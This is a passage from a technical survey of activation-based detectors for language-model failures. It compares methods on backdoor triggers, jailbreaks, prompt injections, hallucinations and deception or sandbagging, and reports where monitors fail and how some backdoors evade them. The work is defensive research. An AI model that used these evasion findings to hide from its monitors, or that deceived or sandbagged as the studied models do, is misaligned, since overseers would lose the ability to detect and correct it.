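| λ | "BadMagic" | "Current year: 2024" | "Discussing OpenAI" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
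| 2 | 15.5% | 2% | 0% |
| 5 | 16.5% | 4% | 76.5% |

The paper argues that attackers can evade detection only up to a point, because hiding the signal in every layer would eventually stop the backdoor from working. The last result is hard to reconcile with a general limit of this kind. Reading every layer did make evasion harder, since at λ = 2 the single-layer version let through 35–98.5% of the same attacks.

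*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* avoids this weakness by not scoring activations at all. It makes many small random changes to the model's weights and records how the loss changes on trusted examples and on the model's own answer to the new prompt. If the new answer depends on the same mechanisms as the trusted ones, the losses should rise and fall together:

score = average over trusted examples i of corr(loss on example i, loss on the new answer)

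A low score signals an anomaly. On language models, the method had an AUC of at least 0.98 across several kinds of backdoor, including some trained to hide from activation-based detectors. It is also closer to ARC's original question, because it tests whether the mechanisms behind normal answers can account for a new answer. But the method has to evaluate each prompt under many versions of the weights, while LCF needs only the prefill that the model runs anyway.

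### Results on jailbreaks and prompt injections

To test LCF on jailbreaks, Min and colleagues used the four models without backdoors and calibrated it on 200 ordinary instructions. They tested 50 prompts with the "do anything now" (DAN) persona, 50 with softer role-play and 200 with optimised GCG suffixes. As a control, they added 100 harmful requests with no jailbreak. The table gives the share of prompts that LCF flagged.

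| Prompts | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAN persona | 92% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Optimised suffix | 65.5% | 84.5% | 99% | 99% |
| Softer role-play | 62% | 100% | 94% | 100% |
| Harmful request, no jailbreak | 27% | 65% | 61% | 92% |
| Normal prompts | 13% | 16.5% | 17% | 22% |

On Llama-3, LCF reacted much more to the jailbreak techniques than to harmful content. On Qwen2.5-14B, it also flagged nearly all the plain harmful requests, so the techniques may contribute little to the high detection rates there. Both results are consistent with a score that measures distance from everyday instructions. The experiments lacked a control using harmless prompts unlike the calibration set, such as a harmless question inside a jailbreak template. Even the measured false-positive rates would produce far more false alarms than correct detections on a service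 where attacks are rare.

LCF can be compared with Zhang and colleagues' LLMScan on the same prompts. LLMScan again used a separate classifier for each model and each kind of prompt, trained on labelled examples. Its AUC was between 0.98 and 1.00 in all 16 cases. The table shows how much lower LCF's AUC was.

| Model | LCF's AUC on jailbreaks | LCF's AUC on plain harmful requests | LLMScan's average lead over all four kinds |
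|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.86–0.93 | 0.65 | 0.16 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.91–0.97 | 0.81 | 0.09 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.92–1.00 | 0.84 | 0.06 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.97–0.99 | 0.94 | 0.03 |

LLMScan ran the model 65 to 113 times per prompt, which took 4.7 to 25 seconds depending on the hardware. Min and colleagues conclude that the models contain evidence of harmful content and that LCF extracts only part of it, especially on the smaller models. This is plausible, but LLMScan's training and test prompts came from the same collections, so it may have learned to recognise which collection a prompt came from instead of whether the prompt is harmful. The gap shrinks as the models get larger, but only the two Qwen models belong to the same family, so this is weak evidence for an effect of size.

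The prompt-injection tests used an email assistant and a tool that answers questions about code. Each of 100 emails and 100 code questions came in three versions: clean, with a hidden instruction to do an unrelated task, and with an instruction to insert malicious code. In one example, a user asks about a payment mentioned in an email. The clean version scored 3.52 on Llama-3, below the threshold of 5.15. The version with a hidden instruction to answer in cipher scored 19.02.

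LCF caught every injected instruction to do another task, on all four models and in both applications. It also caught all the malicious code in emails. In the code questions, it caught 43% of the malicious code on Llama-3, 88% on Qwen2.5-7B, 91% on Gemma-2 and 100% on Qwen2.5-14B. Malicious code is harder to detect when the surrounding text is also code, at least on the smaller models.

Prompt length does not seem to explain the results, because longer injections raised the score less than shorter ones did. But only the injected versions contained extra text. Adding a harmless sentence to the same emails would show whether LCF reacts to instructions or to any passage that doesn't belong.

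### The choice of normal examples

LCF uses the same formula for all three kinds of attack, and the abstract describes it as a single score that needs no tuning for each. But calibration on ordinary instructions did not carry over to emails or code questions, so Min and colleagues recalibrated LCF for each application. They also ran the backdoor tests on altered models and the other tests on clean ones, so no single fitted detector was tested on all three kinds of attack. The experiments support one method that needs no labelled attacks, but they don't show that one fitted detector can cover all three.

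A detector based on distance from normal activations can raise many false alarms when its normal examples leave out a kind of harmless prompt. In *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (2026), one such detector flagged 98.4% of harmless prompts in Swahili. Adding 20 Swahili prompts to its normal examples cut this to 7.6% and left its detection of real failures about as good as before. The fix takes few examples, but someone has to notice the gap first, and a public chatbot receives many kinds of unusual but harmless prompt. The detectors in the same benchmark also missed serious failures, including most cases of insecure code and of deception when calling software functions.

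LCF compares every prompt with a single average profile, even though normal prompts range from recipes to debugging. Chen, Kur and colleagues (2026), in *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection*, use many centres instead. Their simplest method works as follows:

1. Convert the activations of safe prompts into sparse-autoencoder features.
2. Sort the prompts into clusters with similar features.
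3. Keep only the features that are active most often on safe prompts.
4. Score a new prompt by its distance from the nearest cluster's centre, using only those features.

Across six models, this method had an AUC of 0.76–0.94, compared with 0.76–0.91 for distance from a single centre. A linear probe trained on labelled unsafe examples reached 0.97–0.99, so most of the gap between the single-centre method and the probe remained after clustering. When Chen and colleagues used abnormal data, 1% of the total, to adjust the scores, performance became nearly optimal. An operator who can collect even a few examples of a failure should probably use them, though the detector then no longer relies on normal data alone.

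### Where in the model each attack shows up

Min and colleagues also looked at which layers react most to each kind of attack. For each backdoor, they computed how well each layer's score alone separated triggered prompts from clean ones. The table gives the average AUC for the early, middle and late thirds of the model, and the number of backdoors whose best single layer was in each third.

| Model | Early | Middle | Late | Location of the best layer (early / middle / late) |
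|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.68 | 0.81 | 0.82 | 3 / 7 / 4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.61 | 0.79 | 0.89 | 0 / 5 / 9 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.52 | 0.83 | 0.96 | 0 / 3 / 11 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.58 | 0.72 | 0.87 | 0 / 4 / 10 |

Jailbreaks peaked earlier, with the largest deviations in layers 0–5 for the DAN persona and optimised suffixes, and in layers 3–12 for softer role-play. Plain harmful requests peaked in layers 12–23, and prompt injections mostly in the middle layers. Min and colleagues suggest that strange wording disrupts the early processing of tokens, that a hidden instruction competes with the real task in the middle layers, and that a backdoor acts as the model forms its output.

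They call this evidence preliminary, and there are many exceptions. On Llama-3, half of the backdoors peaked in the middle third. The same trigger could also peak in different layers depending on what it caused, as when "Discussing OpenAI" peaked in layer 28 for an insult but in layer 3 for a refusal. Injected instructions to do another task peaked in the last third of the model in four of eight tests, including in the final layer of Qwen2.5-14B (layer 47).

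The comparison also mixes two measures, because the researchers located the peak layer by AUC for backdoors but by the size of the deviation for jailbreaks and injections. If many layers separate triggered from clean prompts almost perfectly, it may matter little which one scores best. The variation in peak depth is a good reason to read every layer. It is too large for an operator to identify the kind of attack from the depth alone, since a late peak could come from a backdoor or an injection.

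### Hallucinations: displacement and dispersion

LCF's near-chance results on hallucinations come from the 817 multiple-choice questions of TruthfulQA. Min and colleagues calibrated LCF on TruthfulQA questions so that the subject matter would not look unusual, then tested whether D was higher for questions the model answered wrongly.

| Model | Questions answered correctly | AUC of D |
|---|---|---|
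| Llama-3-8B | 29.1% | 0.567 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 40.1% | 0.580 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 38.4% | 0.475 |

No single layer did better than 0.62. The score was still weakly related to accuracy on two models. Qwen2.5-7B answered 48% of the questions correctly in the quarter with the lowest scores and 30% in the quarter with the highest. Llama-3's accuracy fell from 36% to 21%, though not steadily. Gemma-2 was most accurate on the questions with the highest scores.

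LCF's problem with hallucinations is likely due in part to its score. Min and colleagues argue that a detector that reads only the prefill should miss hallucinations, because they involve nothing unusual in the input and develop during generation. This can't be the whole explanation, because Orgad and colleagues' trained probes could predict errors from the end of the question alone, though on other datasets.

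The paper describes the problem in terms of displacement and dispersion. In displacement, abnormal profiles have a different centre from normal ones, as they would if a trigger pushed the same layers in the same way each time. In dispersion, they have the same centre but spread more widely around it. EleutherAI's detectors also relied on displacement, since they worked only when the centres of the two kinds of prompt were far enough apart.

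Suppose a detector reads a single number, x, that follows a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 on normal prompts. To flag the most extreme 10% of those prompts, 5% on each side, it has to use the rule |x| > 1.645.

If a failure shifts the average to 3 without changing the spread, about 91% of failures exceed the threshold:

P(|x| > 1.645) ≈ P(Z > 1.645 − 3) = P(Z > −1.355) ≈ 0.91

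where Z is a standard bell curve. If a failure instead leaves the average at 0 and multiplies the variance by 1.73, the standard deviation becomes √1.73, or about 1.315:

P(|x| > 1.645) = 2 · P(Z > 1.645 / 1.315) = 2 · P(Z > 1.25) ≈ 0.21

The detector now catches only 21% of failures, about twice the rate at which it flags normal prompts. The AUC of |x| is 0.97 for the shift and 0.59 for the wider spread. Most of the failures are still near the centre, among the normal prompts, so no threshold can separate the two groups.

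The figure of 1.73 comes from Llama-3. Min and colleagues compared the variance of each layer's score on questions the model answered wrongly with its variance on questions it answered correctly, then averaged the ratio over only the layers where the difference was statistically significant. They also compared the spread of the whole profile for the two sets of questions. The p-value is the chance of a difference at least that large if wrong answers had no effect on the spread.

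| Model | Layers with significantly wider spread | Average variance ratio in those layers | Spread of the whole profile, correct / wrong | p-value for the whole profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 8 of 32 | 1.73 | 0.666 / 0.754 | 0.0002 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 5 of 28 | 1.49 | 0.678 / 0.721 | 0.062 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 4 of 42 | 1.55 | 0.806 / 0.801 | 0.757 |

The evidence that the whole profile is more spread out for wrong answers is clearly significant on Llama-3, borderline on Qwen2.5-7B and absent on Gemma-2. Averaging only the significant layers also makes the effect look larger than it is across the model. On Llama-3, the spread of the whole profile was only 13% greater for wrong answers.

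The one-number example ignores how small effects add up across layers. Suppose a detector adds the squares of 32 independent layer scores and again allows 10% false positives. If the variance is 1.73 times higher in every layer, the detector catches about 82% of failures. If the variance is that much higher in only eight layers, as on Llama-3, it catches about 29%. Real layers are far from independent, so these figures show only that the detection rate depends heavily on how many layers are affected and how they vary together.

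Min and colleagues propose a version of LCF that would test for dispersion directly. It could work only if the extra spread is visible in a single prompt. The variance ratio cannot be computed from one prompt, because it describes how much a layer's score differs between questions, and one question provides only one value per layer. The spread of the whole profile appears to measure differences between the layers for the same question, which a detector could compute for each prompt. But D already reacts strongly when layers that normally agree diverge, and its AUC on Llama-3 was still only 0.567, so it is unclear how much a dispersion score would add.

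## Testing a detector on a failure it was not trained on

Most of the detectors described so far learned from labelled examples of the failure they were later tested on. LCF learned from normal examples, but Min and colleagues recalibrated it for each application. Neither kind of experiment shows whether a detector fitted to one failure would detect another.

### The three-by-three test

A direct test would be to train one detector on jailbreaks, one on backdoor triggers and one on hallucinations, then run each on all three failures without retraining. Nobody seems to have published a table of such results. The closest results come from testing detectors on new examples of the failure they were trained on, which would fill the table's diagonal. The backdoor figures below come from Mahmoud and colleagues' feature classifier.

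| Trained on | Tested on jailbreaks | Tested on backdoors | Tested on hallucinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | Catches some new attacks, misses others | No result | No result |
| Backdoors | No result | AUC of 0.60–0.81 on other backdoors | No result |
| Hallucinations | No result | No result | Usually better than chance on other datasets |

All the tests need to use the same model, and it has to contain a backdoor, since backdoors lie partly in the weights. The tests also need the same set of normal examples. If these were all everyday instructions, a detector could do well in all nine cells just by flagging anything from an unusual source. A better set would include harmless questions inside jailbreak templates, prompts with an innocent phrase where the trigger would go, and factual questions that the model answers correctly. Every detector would be tested on the whole set, with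 the same threshold in each column.

Timing is harder to match because a hallucination label applies to an answer. One solution is to fill in the table twice, once with activations from the end of the prompt and once with activations from the answer. In the second version, only successful jailbreaks should count as failures, since a refusal is a normal answer. A classifier given only the text would provide a baseline for each cell, and testing a copy of the model without the backdoor would show how much the scores in the backdoor column depend on the wording of the trigger.

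A simplified calculation helps to interpret the six empty cells. Suppose activations vary equally in every direction, with a standard deviation of 1, and each failure shifts them by 3 in a direction of its own. A linear probe trained on one failure learns the direction of its shift. If another failure's shift has a cosine similarity of c with that direction, it raises the probe's score by only 3c, and

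AUC = Φ(3c / √2)

where Φ(x) is the chance that a value from a standard bell curve is below x.

| Cosine similarity of the two shifts | AUC on the new failure | Share caught at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 | 75% |
| 0.5 | 0.86 | 20% |
| 0.2 | 0.66 | 4% |
| 0 | 0.50 | 1% |
| −0.3 | 0.26 | Under 0.1% |

A detector with an AUC of 0.86 on an unfamiliar failure would miss four out of five cases at a strict threshold, even though that AUC suggests good transfer. If the similarity is negative, the probe scores the new failure as safer than normal text.

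### New sources of malicious prompts

A detector that misses new examples of the failure it was trained on is unlikely to catch a different failure. AbnorDetector and the probes in *SoK* caught jailbreaks that were not in their training data, but those attacks resembled the training attacks in some respects, and detectors have done worse on harder tests.

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, trained each classifier on activations from harmless instructions and from one of two collections of harmful questions. On new prompts from the same sources, accuracy was at least 98.8% for seven models with 4 to 72 billion parameters. The classifiers caught between 0% and 43% of the harmful requests in two other collections, HarmBench and AdvBench. One classifier for Gemma-3-27B caught no HarmBench requests and 1% of AdvBench requests, but flagged 10% of the harmless prompts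 from a new source.

To find out what the classifiers had learned, the researchers used GPT-4o to turn harmful requests into harmless ones with the same structure, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". Classifiers trained on the original requests still flagged 63–92% of the harmless versions. When GPT-4o also reworded these to remove the original phrasing, they correctly classified 83–100% as harmless. The classifiers also flagged 40–80% of safe questions that contained alarming words, such as how to kill a Python process.

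A simple classifier that counted words and short phrases was 84–100% accurate on prompts from the training sources, so that test did not require any understanding of harm. Wang and colleagues conclude that probes trained on activations to detect harm mainly learn superficial patterns. Their conclusion is convincing for the classifiers they trained, but the activations may still contain a better signal of harm. The harmful and harmless training examples came from different collections, so a classifier could largely tell them apart by phrasing. Zhao, Huang and colleagues found a harmfulness signal by choosing prompts that separated harm from refusal.

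Training on more sources helps, but less than it first appears. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, a probe for Llama-3.1-8B trained on all the other datasets caught 91% of AdvBench, while Wang and colleagues' best classifier for that model caught 42%. But those other datasets included HarmBench, whose activations closely resemble AdvBench's. When both were left out of training, the probe caught only 45% of the two together.

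That result comes from a study that left whole categories of prompt out of training, the closest published experiment to the three-by-three test. The table gives the accuracy on each category, which for attacks is mostly the share caught.

| Category tested | One dataset left out of training | Whole category left out |
|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful requests | 71.1% | 44.6% |
| Jailbreaks | 70.8% | 69.8% |
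| Prompt injections in outside material | 62.3% | 61.6% |
| Normal prompts | 94.2% | 90.5% |

Leaving all the jailbreak datasets out of training hardly affected jailbreak detection, but this may not show transfer from other attacks, because the study's datasets that mix jailbreaks with other attacks seem to have stayed in the training data. The small drop for injections is more informative, although injections were hard to detect even when the training data included other injections.

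The categories explain only part of the variation. When each dataset was left out of training in turn, detection ranged from 63% to 99% across the injection datasets and from 43% to 91% across the datasets of plain harmful requests. Using a larger model did not solve the problem. Accuracy over all the left-out datasets was about 82% for the 8-billion-parameter Llama and 83% for a 70-billion-parameter one.

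Some of this may be due to how the detector reads the model. In *Prompted to Discriminate*, David and Fomin (2026) followed the user's prompt with a short instruction telling the model to classify that prompt. They read the activations at the end of the instruction, then discarded that part of the computation so it could not affect the answer. When each of 13 datasets was held out of training in turn, adding the instruction raised the average AUC by 0.038 on Llama-3.1-8B, 0.032 on Gemma-4-12B and 0.006 on Qwen3.5-9B.

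The instruction worked about as well with the meaningless labels "A" and "B" as with "malicious" and "benign". On Llama, adding an unrelated fact about the ocean had almost no effect on average. The request to classify therefore seems to matter more than the class names, although naming the real classes helped at a false-positive rate of 1%.

On Gemma, prompts from different sources differed from benign ones in different directions. The instruction made these directions more alike, and the AUC on an unseen source rose from 0.74 to 0.93. A linear probe can therefore transfer badly even when the model can represent the new attacks similarly to the old ones. Since the labels "A" and "B" don't refer to any particular failure, researchers could use the same instruction throughout the three-by-three test. The experiments so far cover only malicious prompts, so the instruction may not help with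 hallucinations or with a trigger in a harmless request.

A detector trained on one kind of backdoor can also miss most instances of another. In *Once Poisoned, Arbitrarily Controlled*, AbnorDetector's classifier was trained on one kind of backdoor in models that take images as input, and it caught at most 7.5% of another kind.

### Different kinds of deception

Deception is related to hallucination, but a deceptive model gives a misleading answer because of an instruction or incentive, not because it lacks the facts. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) tested whether one probe could detect deception in ten datasets. The datasets included explicit instructions to lie, pressure to lie on behalf of an employer, and sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test).

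The researchers trained each probe on pairs of system prompts, the instructions a model receives before a conversation. One prompt told Gemma 2 9B to be honest and the other told it to be deceptive. The researchers then supplied the same factual statement as the model's answer in both cases. They ignored the last five tokens, so the probe had to rely more on the effect of the instruction than on whether the statement was true.

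The researchers varied the instructions to make different probes, some of which targeted a particular kind of deception, such as evasion, concealment or a hoax.

| Probe | Average AUC over the ten datasets |
|---|---|
| Standard honest and deceptive instructions | 0.689 |
| Best single probe, chosen on separate examples | 0.721 |
| Best probe for a particular kind of deception, chosen for each dataset | 0.797 |

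The universal probe scored 0.032 higher than the standard probe, and the matched probes scored 0.108 higher than the standard probe. The second figure overstates how well matched probes would perform in use, because the researchers chose them by their scores on the test data. With enough probes to choose from, one will do well partly by luck. To check how much luck mattered, the researchers chose the best of 16 probes on half of a dataset and tested it on the other half. It came first again 45% of the time, compared with about 6% by chance, so luck was not the whole explanation.

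Knowing the kind of deception in advance helped less consistently. Natarajan and colleagues generated a dataset for each of 16 kinds and ran every probe on every dataset. The matching probe beat the standard one on 12 datasets and ranked in the top three on eight, compared with the three expected by chance. Several probes also did well on kinds of deception they did not target. Six of them produced very similar scores, with an average correlation of 0.85. The researchers suggest that many of the probes detect a smaller number of shared signals of an intent to deceive.

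Probes trained directly on each dataset reached an AUC of at least 0.993 on nine of the ten. The activations therefore contained nearly all the information needed for detection, including on the dataset where the standard probe scored 0.374. But these probes may also have learned the peculiarities of each dataset, so their scores don't show that a general detector could do as well.

Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, investigated why a probe might miss available information. They trained probes on Llama-3.1-8B's activations during role-play deception and tested them on sandbagging and two insider-trading datasets. They first reduced the activations to their top 100 principal components, the directions along which the training examples vary most.

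The researchers then looked for a small set of components that would make the probe transfer. Starting with none, they repeatedly added the component that most improved the AUC on labelled examples from the new dataset. The probe's weights still came only from the role-play data. With 8 to 15 components, the probe did almost as well as one trained on the new dataset.

An operator without labels for the unfamiliar failure could not run this search. The researchers therefore had a language model examine the training examples that scored highest and lowest on each component, describe the difference, and rate how likely it was to generalise. They kept 19 components on this basis. The table shows the AUC for the two datasets on which the original probe did worst.

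| Test set | All activations | Components chosen by a language model | Components chosen with test labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting on insider trading | 0.706 | 0.881 | 0.929 |
| Sandbagging | 0.606 | 0.662 | 0.832 |

The language model's choices closed 78% of the gap on insider trading but only 25% on sandbagging. Large weights in the original probe were a poor predictor of which components would transfer. Yoo and Skapars suggest that the components with the largest weights captured surface features of the role-play dataset. Their experiments used one model and one training dataset, so results may differ with other models or datasets.

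Both studies are relevant to the three-by-three test because probes transferred unevenly even within deception, which is a narrower category than "anything abnormal". Transfer between hallucination datasets was also uneven. If a category contains several signals, the result in each cell will depend on which examples the researchers choose to represent it, so they would need several datasets for each failure.

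### An error detector during an attack

An operator may also need a detector for one kind of failure to keep working while another kind is happening. In *Do Benign-Trained Hidden-State Probes Detect Tool Errors Under Adversarial Conditions?*, Bhandari and Lingthep (2026) tested this on AI agents, language models that can use software tools. An agent makes a tool error when it chooses the wrong tool, gives a tool the wrong information or fails to use a tool it needs.

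The researchers trained probes to predict such errors from runs without an attack. They then tested the probes on new tasks, without an attack and during three kinds of attack. For comparison, they measured the model's uncertainty about each token as it wrote the instruction to the tool. The table gives the AUC for what they call system override, the attack that caused the most trouble.

| Model | Probe, no attack | Probe, system override | Uncertainty, no attack | Uncertainty, system override |
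|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.6V-Flash | 0.699 | 0.621 | 0.718 | 0.711 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.621 | 0.575 | 0.799 | 0.782 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.695 | 0.431 | 0.736 | 0.758 |

On Qwen2.5-14B, the probe went from moderately useful to slightly worse than guessing, while uncertainty remained a good predictor. The other attacks did not have this effect. The probe's AUC on that model was 0.702 under prompt injection and 0.731 when the attacker tampered with the tools.

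After correcting for the number of comparisons, Bhandari and Lingthep found six significant differences between the probes and three measures of uncertainty, all from Qwen2.5-14B under system override. These tests compare the probe with the uncertainty measures, so they don't directly show how much the attack harmed the probe. The uncertainty measures also had an advantage because they were calculated from the finished instruction to the tool, whereas the probe had to predict before the model wrote it.

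The cause of the drop is unknown. The attack may have moved the activations into a region that the training runs never reached, or it may have caused different kinds of errors. Either way, an operator who had tested this probe only on ordinary runs would have overestimated how well it would work during an attack.

### Training on a pool of failures

If detectors transfer poorly, the obvious remedy is to train one on all the failures at once. *SALLIE*, which pools jailbreaks and prompt injections, is the best evidence for this approach. It used about 20,000 malicious and 45,000 benign examples of text and images, and the detector does not receive a label for the type of attack.

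For a new prompt, SALLIE finds the k examples with the most similar activations at each layer:

score at layer ℓ = number of malicious examples among the k nearest / k

At each layer, the detector scores a prompt by the fraction of its 10 nearest examples that are attacks, so 7 attacks give a score of 0.7. It then averages the scores over a range of layers and flags the prompt if the average reaches a threshold.

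With settings chosen for the Phi-3.5 model, SALLIE had an F1 of 0.87 over all the test data and flagged 0.5% of benign text prompts. A competing detector had a higher F1 on that model but flagged 32% of the benign text prompts. The test attacks came largely from collections absent from the training data, but the text injections and their benign counterparts shared a source with some of the training examples.

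The threshold did not transfer well to other models or from text to images. On a Gemma model that the researchers had not used to choose the other settings, resetting only the threshold increased F1 by 0.17 on text, to 0.79, and by 0.30 on images, to 0.98. The detector also needed a new set of reference activations from that model. So one design can cover both kinds of attack, but an operator has to fit and calibrate it for each model.

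SALLIE could have succeeded even if jailbreaks and injections don't look alike inside the model, because a nearest-neighbour detector can store jailbreaks in one region and injections in another and count both as malicious. To find out whether jailbreak examples help detect injections, researchers could remove all the injections from the reference set and see how many the detector still catches.

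A linear probe is less flexible, so pooling can make it less accurate. Suppose the three failures in the earlier calculation shift the activations in perpendicular directions. A pooled probe has to point partly towards all three, with a cosine similarity of 1/√3, or about 0.58, to each. Its AUC for each failure is 0.89, compared with 0.98 for a separate probe, and at a 1% false positive rate it catches 28% of cases instead of 75%. It would do no better than chance on a fourth failure whose shift is perpendicular to the other three.

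Extra training data can also make a detector worse in practice. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, the probe was 9.9 percentage points more accurate on one set of email injections when it was trained without the two other injection datasets. A detector trained on pooled data therefore needs to be tested on each type of failure separately, because a good average can hide lower accuracy on one of them.

### Failures that belong to two categories

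A single answer can fall into more than one of the three categories because each is defined by something different. A jailbreak is defined by how a user gets around a restriction, a backdoor by a behaviour's origin in training, and a hallucination by a property of the answer.

A backdoor that switches off refusal has the same effect as a jailbreak, but it depends on a trigger that works only in the altered model. To find out what a detector responds to, researchers could test it on a harmful and a harmless request, each with and without the trigger. A detector of harmful content would flag the harmful request in both cases, while a detector of the trigger would flag both prompts that contain it. A detector of lost refusal should flag only the harmful request with the trigger.

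Mahmoud and colleagues disabled their refusal backdoor in Qwen3-8B by suppressing a feature. Suppressing the same feature also made a backdoor that unlocked harmful answers 89% less successful. The two backdoors have opposite effects on refusal, so the feature can't simply represent refusal or compliance. The researchers suggest that features like this one help the model switch between modes of behaviour, though their exact role remains unclear. Measuring the same feature during ordinary jailbreaks would help to fill one of the empty cells in the three-by-three table.

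Other backdoors produce falsehoods. One of Mahmoud and colleagues' models gave dangerously wrong medical advice when the prompt named a particular country. It also complied with harmful requests, as a jailbroken model would, although its training had not explicitly taught it to.

A hallucination detector might miss falsehoods triggered by a backdoor. The model has learned to give the false answer whenever the trigger is present, so it may show none of the uncertainty that goes with guessing. A probe that looks for a trace of the correct answer might do better, if training left that trace intact. Testing both detectors on triggered falsehoods and on ordinary mistakes would show whether they detect falsehoods in general or only those with certain causes.

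Hallucinations can also help expose a backdoor. *HalluProbe* (Guo, Qin et al., 2026) studied vision-language models, which answer questions about images. Attackers trained these models to name the wrong object, such as a dog, when a trigger was present. This training also slightly biased the models toward mentioning a dog even without the trigger, but the contents of a clear image usually hid this bias.

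HalluProbe brings it out by adding noise to the image, which makes the model rely more on its habits and less on what the image contains. For each possible next word, it combines the model's scores for the noisy and original images:

new score = (1 + λ) × score with noise − λ × score without noise

Suppose λ is 1. If noise raises the score for "dog" from 3 to 5, the new score is 2 × 5 − 3 = 7. If it lowers the score for "cat" from 6 to 4, the new score is 2. The formula therefore favours words that the image does not support.

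The method generates a description in this way for each of 100 ordinary images, and another with a technique that suppresses hallucinations. It keeps the words that appear only in the first description and calculates

backdoor score = share of the most common word − share of the second most common word

If "dog" makes up 20% of these words and the next most common word 4%, the score is 0.16. A clean model's hallucinations vary more from image to image, so no single word should be much more common than the rest. Guo and colleagues report an accuracy of more than 90% across six attacks and three models.

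HalluProbe classifies a whole model based on the words the model produces, so it can't detect whether a particular prompt contains a trigger. It also relies on the backdoor making the model produce one word unusually often, which a backdoor that unlocks many different harmful answers might not do. The defender doesn't need to know the trigger, but does need one known backdoored model to set the threshold.

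Guo and colleagues found a link between a backdoor and the kind of hallucinations a model tends to produce. This link doesn't show that the model's activations look similar when it reads a trigger and when it makes an ordinary mistake. More generally, whether the definitions of two failures overlap doesn't determine whether the failures share an internal signal.

The overlap affects how researchers should build the three-by-three test. If the backdoor unlocks harmful answers, a jailbreak detector could do well in the backdoor column just by recognising harmful requests. If the backdoor produces falsehoods, a hallucination detector could do well by recognising false answers. The main table should therefore use a backdoor with a harmless and truthful effect, such as adding a fixed greeting, and put the mixed cases in separate columns.

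## Using several detectors together: thresholds, false alarms and responses

For now, an operator who wants to catch jailbreaks, backdoors and hallucinations has to run several detectors. They can share one run of the model, so the extra computation is small. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a linear probe reading every layer of the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. Running the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 as a separate classifier needs about 8 billion per token, so three probes together would use about 1/7,000 as many.

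*Undercurrent* (2026) describes software that sends activations from chosen layers and tokens to chosen probes while a model is serving users. An inline probe can stop the answer before the model generates the next token. An asynchronous probe runs alongside the model without slowing it, but may lose data if it falls behind. A jailbreak detector has to run inline to block an answer in time, but a backdoor detector that gathers evidence over many prompts could run asynchronously.

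### Sharing out the false alarms

Suppose three detectors each flag 5% of normal exchanges (a prompt and its answer), and their errors are independent. A normal exchange gets past all three with probability 0.95³, or about 0.857, so together they flag

1 − 0.95³ ≈ 14.3%

of normal exchanges. To keep the total at 5%, each detector needs a false-positive rate of

1 − 0.95^(1/3) ≈ 1.7%

Different detectors' false alarms may overlap. Three detectors that each wrongly flag 5% of harmless exchanges would have a combined false-alarm rate of 5% if they all flagged the same exchanges, and 15% if they never flagged the same one. An operator can measure the actual combined rate by running all three on the same calibration set.

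Stricter thresholds also miss more failures. In the earlier example of three failures with perpendicular shifts, at a total false-positive rate of 5%, each specialised probe catches about 81% of cases of its own failure, while one probe trained on all three catches about 53%. If all three shifts point the same way, a single probe catches 91% of cases of each failure and the other two probes are redundant.

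False alarms also add up when a detector checks the same task repeatedly, as it might with an AI agent. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* calculates that a 5% false alarm rate per check becomes 22.6% over five independent checks and 40.1% over ten. Three independent detectors that each made ten checks would flag 79% of normal tasks. The designer should therefore set the threshold using the false alarm rate per task, though even this threshold may not carry over to new data. In one of the paper's experiments, thresholds intended to flag 10% of safe cases flagged 18.7–20.0% of them on the test set. A probe in the same experiment had an AUC of 0.92 but caught none of the 38 unsafe cases at its 5% threshold.

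Thresholds can also become outdated when a developer updates the model. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) found that updates changed the false-positive rate at a fixed threshold while barely changing the AUC. Rechecking the AUC therefore missed most of the problems, but most were caught by estimating the false-positive rate on a trusted set of harmless prompts. An operator with three detectors would have to repeat this check for each one after every update.

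### How many alarms are real

The share of alarms that are real depends on how common the failure is:

share of alarms that are real = πd / (πd + (1 − π)f)

Here π is the share of cases that are failures, d is the share of failures the detector catches, and f is its false-positive rate. Suppose one prompt in 1,000 is a jailbreak and the detector catches 90% of jailbreaks. Out of 100,000 prompts, it catches 90 of the 100 jailbreaks. The table shows how many false alarms it also raises.

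| False-positive rate | False alarms per 100,000 prompts | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 14,985 | 0.6% |
| 5% | 4,995 | 1.8% |
| 1% | 999 | 8.3% |
| 0.1% | 100 | 47% |
| 0.01% | 10 | 90% |

The first row is realistic for some research detectors, since Min and colleagues measured rates of 13–22% for LCF in their jailbreak tests. The lower rows are optimistic because they assume 90% detection. At a 1% false-positive rate, the best average detection rate in *Beyond AUROC* was 42%, which would make only 4% of alarms real.

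Hallucinations are much more common than jailbreaks in many uses, so at the same detection and false-positive rates, a larger share of hallucination alarms are correct. If a fifth of answers contain an error, and a detector catches 70% of them while flagging 10% of correct answers, 64% of its alarms are correct. On a model with no backdoor, all of a backdoor detector's alarms are false, so a single alarm is weak evidence of a backdoor. Repeated alarms on prompts that share a word or phrase would be a better reason to investigate.

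### Choosing a response

A jailbreak alarm concerns one request. The system can refuse that request, or stop an answer it has already started, and keep serving other users.

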